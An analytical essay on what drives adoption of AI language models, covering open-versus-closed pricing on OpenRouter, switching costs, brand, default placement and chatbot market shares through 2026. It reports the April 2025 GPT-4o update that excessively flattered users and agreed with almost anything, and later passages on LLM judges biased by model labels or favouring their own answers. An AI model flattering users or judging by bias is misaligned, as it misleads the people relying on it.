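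A model can also be heavily used without retaining its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no loyal group of users, yet it handled about two-thirds as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most heavily used models on the platform. It was cheap and fast, and new users replaced those who left. Some DeepSeek models had users who left and returned a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these people tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their purpose. If so, this would be a clear case of a model's own traits determining its adoption.

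### The price gap between open and closed models

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025. Benchmark score alone explained only 10% of the variation in the logarithm of price, and whether a model was open mattered far more. An open model cost about 86% less than a closed model with the same score, and other versions of the regression put the saving nearer 90%. If buyers had cared only about benchmark scores and price, open models should have dominated this market in 2025.

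Yet closed models handled most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues summarise open models' share as below 30%, although their weekly series rises to 45% in August 2025 and falls to 25% in December. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third by late 2025. The estimates differ partly because they cover different months, but in all of them the cheaper open models handled less than half of the tokens.

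In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Closed models handled 80% of tokens on average and cost about six times as much, but led by only about 10% on key benchmarks. Open models usually caught up within three to six months. Moving customers from closed models to better open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

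Nagle and Yue extend this to the whole market and estimate possible savings of $24.8 billion in 2025. The figure is uncertain because they put OpenRouter's share of the market at just under 1%, and the rest may buy differently. They also stress that customers are not necessarily irrational. The savings are real only if nothing matters except price and benchmark scores, and the size of the figure suggests that something else does too.

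Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's price against its total use and found an almost flat line, on which a model that cost 10% less had under 1% more use. Customers may not notice prices, but the plot can't establish that, because expensive models tend to be better, and quality raises use while price lowers it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model from China, and handled about 9,000 times as many tokens. To see how buyers respond to price, one has to compare use of the same model at different prices.

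### The same weights at different hosts

Open models make it possible to separate the effect of a model's own traits from other causes of adoption, because any company with enough computing power can download the weights and sell access. By December 2025, OpenRouter had 14 models that were each offered by at least ten companies. A model's own traits are the same at every host, so any difference in use between hosts must come from something outside the model, such as the host's price, speed or reputation.

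Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of this kind. When they compared all models on the same day, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% fewer tokens. When they compared only hosts of the same model on the same day, and allowed for lasting differences between hosts, a 1% higher price went with 1.11% fewer. A host that cut its price by 10% would therefore handle about 12% more tokens. Delay mattered less. A host that took twice as long to start answering handled about 9% fewer tokens.

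In the same comparison, price, speed, context length (how much text a model accepts at once) and the date together explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of tokens. Adding the identity of the model raised this to 76%, and adding each host's usual share of a model and each model's daily fluctuations raised it to 97%. Which model is on offer therefore matters a great deal, and so does who offers it, even when the weights are the same. The rise from 34% to 76% does not measure S, because a model's identity includes its maker's name and publicity as well as its traits, and because the sample contains only open models.

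Some of the 1.11% response to price may be automatic, because developers who don't choose a host themselves leave the choice to OpenRouter's software, which favours cheap and reliable hosts. Busy hosts also slow down, which makes it hard to tell whether speed attracts customers.

Hosts of the same model may not run quite identical weights, because some round the numbers to save memory. Some also accept shorter inputs than others. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in speed, input length and error handling between hosts of the same model in late 2025. Li, He and colleagues run a competing service called AI Ping, and they did not check that every host ran the exact weights it advertised. In one of their simulations, choosing the host by price cut the cost of a Qwen model by 38% compared with buying from its maker. In another,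 choosing by speed roughly doubled how fast a DeepSeek model produced text.

Li and colleagues also found that wide availability does not guarantee adoption. Many hosts listed a model called QwQ-32B, but few customers used it. This is weak evidence that a model's traits matter, since buyers may have preferred other models. However, Li and colleagues also mention release timing and the difficulty of switching models as possible reasons.

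The price response gives a rough estimate of how large closed models' advantages other than quality and price must have been. Suppose an open and a closed model have equal scores, the open one costs a tenth as much, and the closed one still handles three times the tokens. Among hosts of identical weights, a price ten times lower goes with about 13 times the use (10 to the power 1.11). If price worked as strongly between models, the closed model's other advantages would have to multiply its use by about 39 (13 × 3). In the logit model that is 3.7 units, far more than the gap between the best and worst quality in the earlier invented example.

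Price almost certainly affects the choice between models less than the choice between hosts of the same model, since two different models are poorer substitutes than two copies of one. If use rose by only 0.5% for each 1% cut in price, the factor would be about 9.5, or 2.25 units. Even the lower figure leaves a large gap to explain, whether by a trait the benchmarks miss or an advantage outside the model.

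### Trust, distribution or missed quality

Benchmarks probably miss much of what developers pay for. The eight tests in the Intelligence Index consist mostly of self-contained problems, whereas a typical programming request in 2025 contained more than 20,000 tokens of existing code and other material. The model often has to run other programs, read the results and continue for many steps. Aubakirova and colleagues found that this kind of use was concentrated in a few models, especially Claude. A model that loses track of its task halfway through a long job is of little use to a programmer, even if it scores well on benchmarks. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi interprets the price gap as demand for qualities that intelligence scores leave out.

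Nagle and Yue measured quality with both exam questions and ratings from LMArena, a website that collects blind comparisons of answers, which weakens this explanation a little. But people on LMArena mostly judge short conversations, so the ratings probably miss the same long tasks.

Distribution in the ordinary sense is a less likely explanation on OpenRouter, which lists open and closed models side by side. No phone maker or office software chooses for the customer there, although apps that run on OpenRouter do choose models for their users, as the Grok case showed. Cloud contracts matter more elsewhere. During the Azure study, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a firm that bought only through Azure could not have chosen Claude, however good it was.

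The remaining explanation is trust and reputation. Buyers may expect better support from a large American company, or worry about what happens to their data. Nagle and Yue list aversion to foreign models as a possible cause, because many of the best open models are Chinese, but they can't separate its effect from brand loyalty or the expense and effort of switching. Aversion cannot have been general, since Chinese open models went from about 1% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

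Several comparisons could tell these explanations apart. For example, an American company can host a Chinese model on its own machines, so that no data reaches the developer. Buyers who fear for their data should use the model at the American host but avoid it at a Chinese one, while buyers who distrust the model itself should avoid it at both.

OpenAI's brand may have helped its open models. They were released in August 2025 and had handled 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter by the end of November. Models from Mistral, a French company with a longer record in open models, handled 2.92 trillion over the whole 13 months. But OpenRouter was growing fast, which favours late arrivals, and OpenAI's models may have been popular because they were good. Comparing them with unfamiliar open models that have the same scores and price would be a fairer test of the brand's effect.

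Companies sometimes put a model on OpenRouter under a false name before its official launch, which is close to an ideal experiment for separating brand from quality. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 there as Optimus Alpha. If use jumps when the real name appears, the increase measures the effect of the brand, because the weights have not changed. But Optimus Alpha was free, so the price changed along with the name. A company that kept the price fixed would produce much cleaner evidence.

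The market has changed since these studies, and the claim that open models hold under 30% of tokens is now out of date, at least on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz reported in 2026 that open models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese developers of open models handled more than half of the tokens of the nine largest vendors by mid-April, and total volume had grown elevenfold in a year.

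The reversal counts against the idea that closed models had a fixed advantage from trust or habit, because reputations usually change slowly and the gap closed within months. Better open models are the simplest explanation, and Tunguz found that open-model use jumped after each cluster of releases. But the shares could have changed without customers switching. If closed models held two-thirds of the tokens in spring 2025 and 31% of a total eleven times as large a year later, closed-model volume still grew about fivefold. Much of the new open-model use may come from automated software that uses many cheap tokens and that nobody would have built at closed-model prices.

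Although cheap models led in tokens in 2026, expensive ones may still be well ahead in revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, as they did on average in 2025, a 31% share of tokens would bring them about 73% of the spending. Codesota also warns that token counts understate the most expensive vendors.

### Traits that win users without serving them

Some traits that attract people to a model do them no good, and flattery is the best-known example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew the update within days because the model was praising users excessively and agreeing with almost anything they proposed. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, although some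 expert testers felt that something was off.

Here users' ratings favoured a trait that worked against their interests. Users won by flattery count towards S, but OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could tell how many it would have won or kept. That decision also fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, since people noticed an unwanted trait and removed it. They noticed because the flattery was absurd, and a milder version that raised satisfaction slightly might have passed every test.

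Role-play is a less clear case. Nearly 60% of the role-play tokens that Aubakirova and colleagues analysed involved role-playing games, and 15% involved adult content. Many role-play users want a model that doesn't lecture or refuse, and a permissive model serves them well. The same permissiveness could harm someone who is isolated or in distress, and token counts rise equally in both cases.

Measuring adoption in tokens can make an inefficient model look more popular than it is. A long-winded model produces more tokens for the same job, although on OpenRouter the effect is small. The average request there has about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, so doubling the length of the answers would raise the total by only 6%. The effect is larger when a model needs twice as many steps to finish a task, because the software usually sends the whole input again at each step. Such a model could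 use nearly twice as many tokens as a more competent rival. Customers pay for the extra tokens, so they have a reason to leave if they measure the cost of a finished job and not just the price per token.

### Why developers should respond most to quality

Professional developers can catch such faults more easily than most people. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints can run a thousand old complaints through two models and count the errors. Programmers can see whether a model's code works, however flattering its replies are. On OpenRouter, all the models work through the same connection, so a developer can often switch by editing one line of code. Customers there also see the prices of rival models side by side and pay for what they use, whereas chatbot subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee.

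For these reasons S should be higher here than in almost any other part of the market. It may be higher on OpenRouter than among developers in general, because people who want to compare models have a reason to join a marketplace, while a firm that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from the maker. OpenRouter is also small. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) puts its share at about 2% of the tokens that people and companies use worldwide each month.

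Even so, many of these customers don't move to the newest or best model. Li and colleagues found that older versions of Qwen and DeepSeek kept substantial traffic after their successors appeared. The research group MIT FutureTech, in *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, was surprised to see this on OpenRouter too, given how easy it is to swap models there. Changing the line of code is easy, but checking the result may not be. A developer who has spent weeks adjusting instructions to one model has to test everything again with another, and may find that a model with higher scores breaks something that used to work. Some of those who stay may also prefer the older model's style, in which case they stay because of the model's own traits, not the effort of switching.

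People who use a chatbot to plan meals or draft letters rarely run such tests, so a modest lead in quality should cause far fewer of them to switch models than it does on OpenRouter.

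## Early entry, habit and brand

Someone who never compares chatbots will probably keep using the first one that worked. For many people that was ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and Google began letting the public try Bard, later renamed Gemini, the same month. A release date is an extrinsic factor, so S is lower if ChatGPT kept users because it came first. But a four-month head start matters years later only if something preserves it.

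### What could preserve an early lead

Awareness is the simplest possible explanation. About two years after ChatGPT launched, the product-research company UserTesting surveyed knowledge workers and found that far more of them knew of and used ChatGPT than any other chatbot. Rivals can catch up on awareness by spending money on advertising. Anthropic advertised Claude during the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026), spending on search ads for Claude also grew faster over the year than for ChatGPT or Gemini, though it was still the smallest of the three.

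Habit is harder to measure. Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, measures "stickiness", the share of an app's monthly users who open it on a given day. ChatGPT had the highest stickiness of the four apps compared. Claude's was slightly higher than Gemini's, although Gemini had many times as many users. High stickiness doesn't prove habit, because people also come back every day to a product that works well. Although a rival can't copy a habit, it can interrupt one by giving people a reason to open a different app.

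Stored information makes a chatbot harder to leave. eWeek's *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)* lists the reasons that 790 readers gave for staying with ChatGPT. They mentioned price, its memory of them, its Projects feature ("it knows my projects"), habit, and personal uses such as parenting advice and health coaching. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll can't show how common these reasons are.

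A user can move some of this information by asking the old chatbot to write out everything it has stored and pasting the answer into the new one. Import tools, such as the one Anthropic offers for Claude, make this quicker. A written summary carries over facts such as the user's job or a preference for short answers, but it leaves out most of the detail in years of conversations and uploaded files. The tools should therefore help most when the old chatbot has stored only a page or so about the user.

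Usage figures are not enough to tell whether import tools have lowered switching costs (the time, money, data or habits a user loses by changing product). Many people who import their memories have already decided to switch, so counting imports would overstate the effect. A company could measure it by offering the tool to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half stay.

Integration into work is the hardest of these for a rival to undo. The rival can make the connection easy to change, but the customer still has to retest the instructions it gives the model and retrain its staff.

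Trust in a name also takes time to build. People who have had three years of adequate answers from ChatGPT know more about it than about a newcomer. But unlike a firm's integration work, that trust can disappear within weeks because of something the AI company does.

### ChatGPT's users and share since launch

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and twice that by August 2024 (Willison, 2024). OpenAI's Nick Turley put the figure at 500 million at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced 800 million that October (WERSM, *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*), and the count was about 900 million in February 2026 (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026). It was approaching a billion in July, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped (The Next Web, *OpenAI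 hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026), and was 1.2 billion by the end of September.

The number of users has grown in every period, but ChatGPT's market share has not. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic, uses Similarweb's estimates of visits to the websites of seven large chatbots. The last column below gives the natural logarithm of ChatGPT's share divided by Claude's. In the logit model, traits and distribution together must account for this gap.

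| Month | ChatGPT | Claude | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 1.4% | 4.0 |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 1.4% | 4.0 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 2.3% | 3.5 |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 2.3% | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 8.2% | 1.9 |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 11.7% | 1.6 |

ChatGPT kept growing in spring 2025 even though a rival was ahead on quality. Fradkin (2025) notes in *Demand for LLMs* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, was Google's first model to reach the best scores on a variety of benchmarks. ChatGPT's share of visits rose between February and May, and it gained about 200 million weekly users between the end of March and August. Developers on OpenRouter adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly in the same months, so the benchmark lead did matter to people who compared models.

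ChatGPT's share then fell from at least 78% in August 2025 to a low of 53.7% in May 2026. At first, Gemini gained most of what ChatGPT lost. Gemini's visits began to climb steeply around September, before Google released Gemini 3 late in the year, so that model can't have started the climb. Google was also building Gemini more deeply into its search engine at the time. ChatGPT recovered a few points over the summer of 2026 while most of its rivals shrank.

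ChatGPT lost share mostly because other sites grew. Between October 2025 and October 2026, monthly visits to the seven sites rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion, while ChatGPT's fell from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion. Awareness, habit and trust may have kept ChatGPT's existing users, but they did not bring it the additional web traffic.

Web visit counts don't include people who use the phone apps. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Many people probably moved to the app, so use can grow even when web traffic is flat.

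Other counts give quite different shares. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, put ChatGPT's share of users at 46.4% in May 2026, down 18.9 points since December 2024, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Drops Below 50%* (2026). Comscore counts the questions a volunteer panel types. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of those fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026.

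The analysis firm Graphite, however, gave ChatGPT 81.4% of all visits from July to September 2026, according to Playtech's *ChatGPT își revine spectaculos și atrage peste 81% din traficul chatboturilor AI* (2026). Graphite counted 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, about ten times Similarweb's figure for the website. According to AI Productivity's *AI Assistants Now Handle 56% as Much Query Volume*, an earlier Graphite report added app use to web traffic, which would explain the difference. If so, ChatGPT has roughly half of the users and four-fifths of the visits, which is what we would expect if its users have the strongest daily habit. Comscore's figure of 50% of questions doesn't fit this explanation, although its panel may not resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide.

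### People who moved to Claude

More than half of the fall in the log gap came between January and April 2026, when the gap dropped from 3.3 to 1.9. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Super Bowl ads promoted Claude as ad-free just as ChatGPT was starting to show ads to its free users. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in the US App Store. Claude's web visits more than doubled, from 290 million in February to 614 million in March.

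These events changed what people thought of Anthropic and made free use of ChatGPT less pleasant, which is close to a price rise, but they didn't change what Claude could do. Reputation can therefore erode an early lead as well as protect one, and both effects are extrinsic to the models. The decline in ChatGPT's share is evidence against strong lock-in, but not that users were responding to better models.

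The evidence on how many of the newcomers stayed is mixed. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), which counts clicks from chatbots to other websites, reports that Claude's March spike cooled in April as the "QuitGPT" campaign to abandon ChatGPT subsided. In Comscore's data, Claude's desktop conversations fell from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June, still about 20 times the October 2025 level. But Similarweb estimates that visits to Claude rose to 824 million in April and stayed near a billion from May to September.

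Publicity may have led people to try Claude, and some may have stayed because of the model's own traits. Comparing the retention of people who arrived in March with that of people who arrived in a quiet month would help separate the two effects. The next large rise in visits to Claude, 24% in October 2026, followed three model releases between 22 September and 7 October. Momentic cautions that the data can't be used to attribute the visits to any of those releases.

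Outages and national bans would be better tests than publicity, because they force people to try something else for a known period. If nearly everyone returned as soon as ChatGPT was available again, preference or stored data would be a more likely reason than mere habit, since the interruption would have broken the habit.

### Using more than one model

Switching costs matter less to people who already use several models, a practice that economists call multihoming. Demirer and colleagues found that, among firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure, the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to slightly under half two years later.

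Most firms that used several models put over 90% of their use on one of them, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the typical firm experiments with other models rather than relying on them for particular jobs. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm that combined GPT-4 with GPT-4o counted as using several models even if it never tried a rival's product. The figures are therefore better evidence of how firms move between versions than of brand loyalty.

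Coding and chat apps on OpenRouter spread their use more widely across models. Fradkin found that in April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second in both, and several other models had substantial use. SillyTavern, an app for conversations with invented characters, leaned towards DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc, another chat app, mostly used cheap, fast models. These are totals for each app, so an app could have a mix of models even if every user stuck to one.

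The best figures for ordinary users are estimates of audience overlap. Salience (2026), an agency summarising Similarweb's research, gives 494 million users for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude. Only 29 million people use all three, which is about a third of Claude's users but only 6% of ChatGPT's, so a Claude user is much more likely than a ChatGPT user to have compared the main chatbots. Most people who use ChatGPT may never have tried the others seriously, in which case their loyalty is weak evidence of which model they would prefer.

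The totals are far below OpenAI's own user count and close to Similarweb's estimates of website visitors, so they probably leave out the apps. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work would then be counted as using only Claude, so the true overlap is probably larger.

### New versions that replace old ones

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell at once. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1, the other models he tracked. A later study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that the old model lost nearly as much use as the new one gained. Much the same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7.

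Under the simple logit model, Claude 3.7 would have drawn from every existing AI model in proportion to each one's share. But it drew almost entirely from Claude 3.5, which shows that Claude's users differed from other models' users in some way the logit model leaves out.

Fradkin offers two explanations. One is that customers who wanted the best coding model, and could pay for it, were already using Claude 3.5 and found it easy to move to its successor. In that case, the users came for a trait that both versions had. The other is that some customers were loyal to Anthropic or to the Sonnet name. In that case, the new model got its users from its predecessor, and a weaker model with the same name might have kept many of them too.

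Prices and test scores alone don't show whether programmers choose a model out of brand loyalty. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. On Aider, a code-editing benchmark, Gemini scored 72.9% and Claude, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60.4%. Programmers who kept paying more for Claude may have been loyal to the brand, but they may also have noticed strengths the benchmark missed, which Fradkin calls better "vibes", or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude.

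Use of Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 arrived, which suggests that at least some customers stayed because the model suited their work. Loyalty to Anthropic can't explain staying with the older of two Anthropic models, but a preference for how 3.7 worked can, and so can the effort of testing a replacement. The clearest test of brand would be a disappointing Claude release. Loyal customers would adopt it anyway, and customers who came for the coding would stay with the old version or leave.

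### Judging answers without the name

The difference between blind and labelled results measures how much a chatbot's name affects people's choices. Suppose two chatbots each win half the votes when names are hidden, and the better-known one wins 60% when names are shown. In the logit model, the better-known name then adds ln(60/40), or about 0.4 units. ChatGPT led Claude by 1.6 units in October 2026, so a name effect of that size would explain a quarter of the lead.

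For a ranking called Humaine, almost 25,000 people talked with two anonymous chatbots and chose the better one. According to BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*, a model earned one point for beating another and half a point for a tie, so the maximum with 28 models was 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.75. Tom's Guide reported the same ranking under the title *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*. ChatGPT, the most used chatbot, was therefore not the one people liked best when names were hidden, although a short test conversation misses benefits such as memory.

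Far fewer studies compare the same answers with and without labels. Pulse Labs' *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses*, from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, gave no numbers for the claim in its title, so it carries little weight. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people saw answers written by a human or an AI, with the source either hidden or disclosed. People preferred the AI's answers only when the source was hidden. This shows that a label can change a judgement, but the experiment did not compare AI brands.

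In a controlled experiment, 162 people each worked with one of six models on three tasks, after reading a page that described the model accurately, overstated its ability or understated it. People who read the inflated description rated their model more favourably, but the quality of their work depended only on the model's actual ability. A strong reputation can therefore raise users' satisfaction without improving their results, and users who judge by impression might never notice the difference.

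Labels also affect the AI models that companies use to judge other models' answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as judges. It found that the label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the text, that "Gemini" lowered them, and that false labels could shift preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that such tests can't separate a judge's preference for itself from the effect of the name's reputation.

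A larger test suggests that names matter less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without the models' names. Most of the judges' preference for their own model's answers was present without names, and showing the names reduced it slightly, by an average of 0.09 of a rank. The judges were probably responding to style or formatting, which are intrinsic traits. These results matter for adoption only where software makes the choice, and they don't measure how much names sway people.

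### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and stopped letting ChatGPT users choose GPT-4o, which many of them had been using. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the ChatGPT forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost immediately. Some users had lost a way of working that depended on a particular model. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He also said that a fault in the software that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of the first day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

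The episode was close to a controlled experiment, which is rarely possible with market data. The model changed while the app, the company's name and each user's history stayed the same, and people objected. Brand and awareness can't explain a preference for one OpenAI model over another, so these users must have liked how GPT-4o behaved or grown used to it. However, the protesters were probably not typical of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, and the first-day fault made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

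Blind tests suggest that the preference for GPT-4o was partly real. Surge AI, a company that collects human judgements of AI, asked 490 evaluators to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled only "A" and "B". Over 850 interactions, they slightly preferred GPT-4o, according to Heiner's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy*. Surge AI characterised GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could vote between the two models without seeing their names. People reported split results from it, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, but visitors chose whether to take part and whether to report their results.

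So GPT-4o attracted some of its users through one of its own traits, which may have been the same eagerness to please that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. The protest also shows that switching is a limited measure of preference. Many of those who complained asked OpenAI to bring the old model back, yet ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million in August to 800 million in October.

Altman said that OpenAI would watch how much people used the older models when deciding how long to offer them, so continued use could keep GPT-4o available for longer. That use would shape later models only if OpenAI carried over what those users liked about GPT-4o.

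## Default placement and bundling

An assistant has default placement when people get it without choosing it, and a company bundles an assistant by selling or installing it with another product. Both give a model potential users whatever its quality, so both are extrinsic factors. Google, Microsoft and Meta could add an assistant to products that hundreds of millions of people already used, while OpenAI had to persuade people to visit a website or install an app.

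Default placement only gives people the opportunity to use an assistant, so reach (how many people have it in front of them) differs from trial (how many have used it at least once) and continued use (how many keep coming back). Companies usually publish monthly users, a figure that mixes trial with continued use because someone who opened the assistant once by accident counts as much as someone who used it every day.

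### Why people keep the default

Some people keep the default because they never think about the alternatives, and others because they decide that changing a setting isn't worth the effort. People may also treat the default as a recommendation from their phone maker or employer, an effect known as implied endorsement. Someone who has only ever used the default may believe the alternatives are worse than they are.

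People may also use the default because they like it, since a phone maker has good reason to install what most of its customers want. A default's high market share is therefore weak evidence that placement caused its popularity. Better evidence comes from changing the default, or making people choose, while the products stay the same.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment on search engines. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on a computer and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to groups.

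| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left people alone | about 40% |

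Asking people to choose had almost no effect, even though 56% of the Google users had named the browser's default as a reason for using Google. Inattention and effort therefore did not keep most of them there. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. A third of those who switched for the payment stayed with Bing after the payments ended, and the gap between their quality ratings of the two search engines narrowed by about a third. Of those later asked why they had stayed, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said that they had got used to it.

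Inattention kept some people in the default-change group on Bing. Two months after a two-day trial, 46% of those who had accepted the offer were still using it. Of those who stayed and answered the exit survey, 38% said they preferred Bing, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble. Comparing this group with the paid-trial group gives only a rough measure of inattention, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one.

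Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. Suppose a fraction φ of people never pay attention and always keep the default. The alternative's share is then

share of the alternative = (1 − φ) × F(b − c)

Here b is how much better people on average believe the alternative to be, c is the effort of switching, and F converts their difference into the proportion of attentive people who choose the alternative. They estimated that φ is 34% and c is close to zero. If two products are equally good and everyone knows it, half of the 66% who are attentive choose the alternative, so it gets 33% and the default gets 67%. In the logit model used earlier, the default's advantage is ln(67/33), or about 0.7 units, a little under half of ChatGPT's lead over Claude in web visits in October 2026.

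The experiment also tested how strongly people respond to quality. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the least relevant first. They rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, though the true fall could have been as large as 9 points. Either way, a large drop in quality moved few people within two weeks, as we would expect where S is low.

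Allcott and colleagues then used the model to simulate changes to the market. If everyone paid attention, switched without effort and judged quality correctly, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would keep using a search engine they liked less. A screen that offered the choice only after a period with Bing would take 15 points from Google and leave users about as well off as before.

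The participants were younger, richer and better educated than most Americans, and none of them took part on a phone, where changing a default may take more effort. Three of the researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research and another had consulted for Google, so the team had ties to both competitors.

### From search engines to chatbots

People can't easily judge a chatbot without using it, so trying one probably affects their choice, as it does in search. A choice screen listing six chatbots would do little for the unfamiliar ones. But in search the familiar product was also the default, whereas ChatGPT is the familiar chatbot and Google, Microsoft and Meta control the defaults.

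Someone whose new laptop comes with Copilot may therefore resemble the experiment's Bing users, most of whom used Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google. Those paid to try Google for two weeks were no more likely to end up using it, probably because they already knew what it was like. Only 65 Bing users took part, so these figures are rough.

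A search default also has an advantage over a chatbot icon because people already type searches into the browser's address bar, and the default determines which search engine handles them. People have to choose to open Copilot, and they can open ChatGPT instead. Defaults should therefore matter most where the assistant is part of something people already do, such as typing a question into Google or asking Siri for help.

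Even a new ability may not be enough to overcome a default. Microsoft added AI chat to Bing before Google added it to its search engine, and some observers expected Bing to gain share, but *Market or Markets?* (2024) notes that this did not appear to be happening. Google had its own version by May 2023, so the lead was short. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 29% of Bing users and 8.7% of Google users gave AI features as a reason for their choice, so the feature may have mattered to a small group.

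### Gemini in Android, Search and Workspace

Google has built Gemini into Android phones, Google Search and its Workspace office software. The Gemini app had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, 450 million in July and 650 million in October (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up*, 2025). It had 950 million in July 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*), and Google announced one billion that October.

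Placement alone doesn't explain why the Gemini app's growth sped up. The app gained about 25 million users a month in spring 2025 and about 67 million a month that summer and early autumn, although Android was already on billions of phones. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, partly credited the growth to Nano Banana, an image generator in the app that became an internet craze. That would also explain why Gemini's web traffic took off around September. The ability to make good images is a trait of the model itself, but placement may have multiplied its effect, because many people who saw the images already had the app on their phones.

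Gemini's daily users tripled in the year to July 2026 while its monthly users roughly doubled, so the share of monthly users who open it on a given day rose by about 40%. Google had already placed Gemini widely in 2025, so more of this change probably came from a better or more familiar product than from reach. Even so, ChatGPT had more weekly users in autumn 2026 than Gemini had monthly users.

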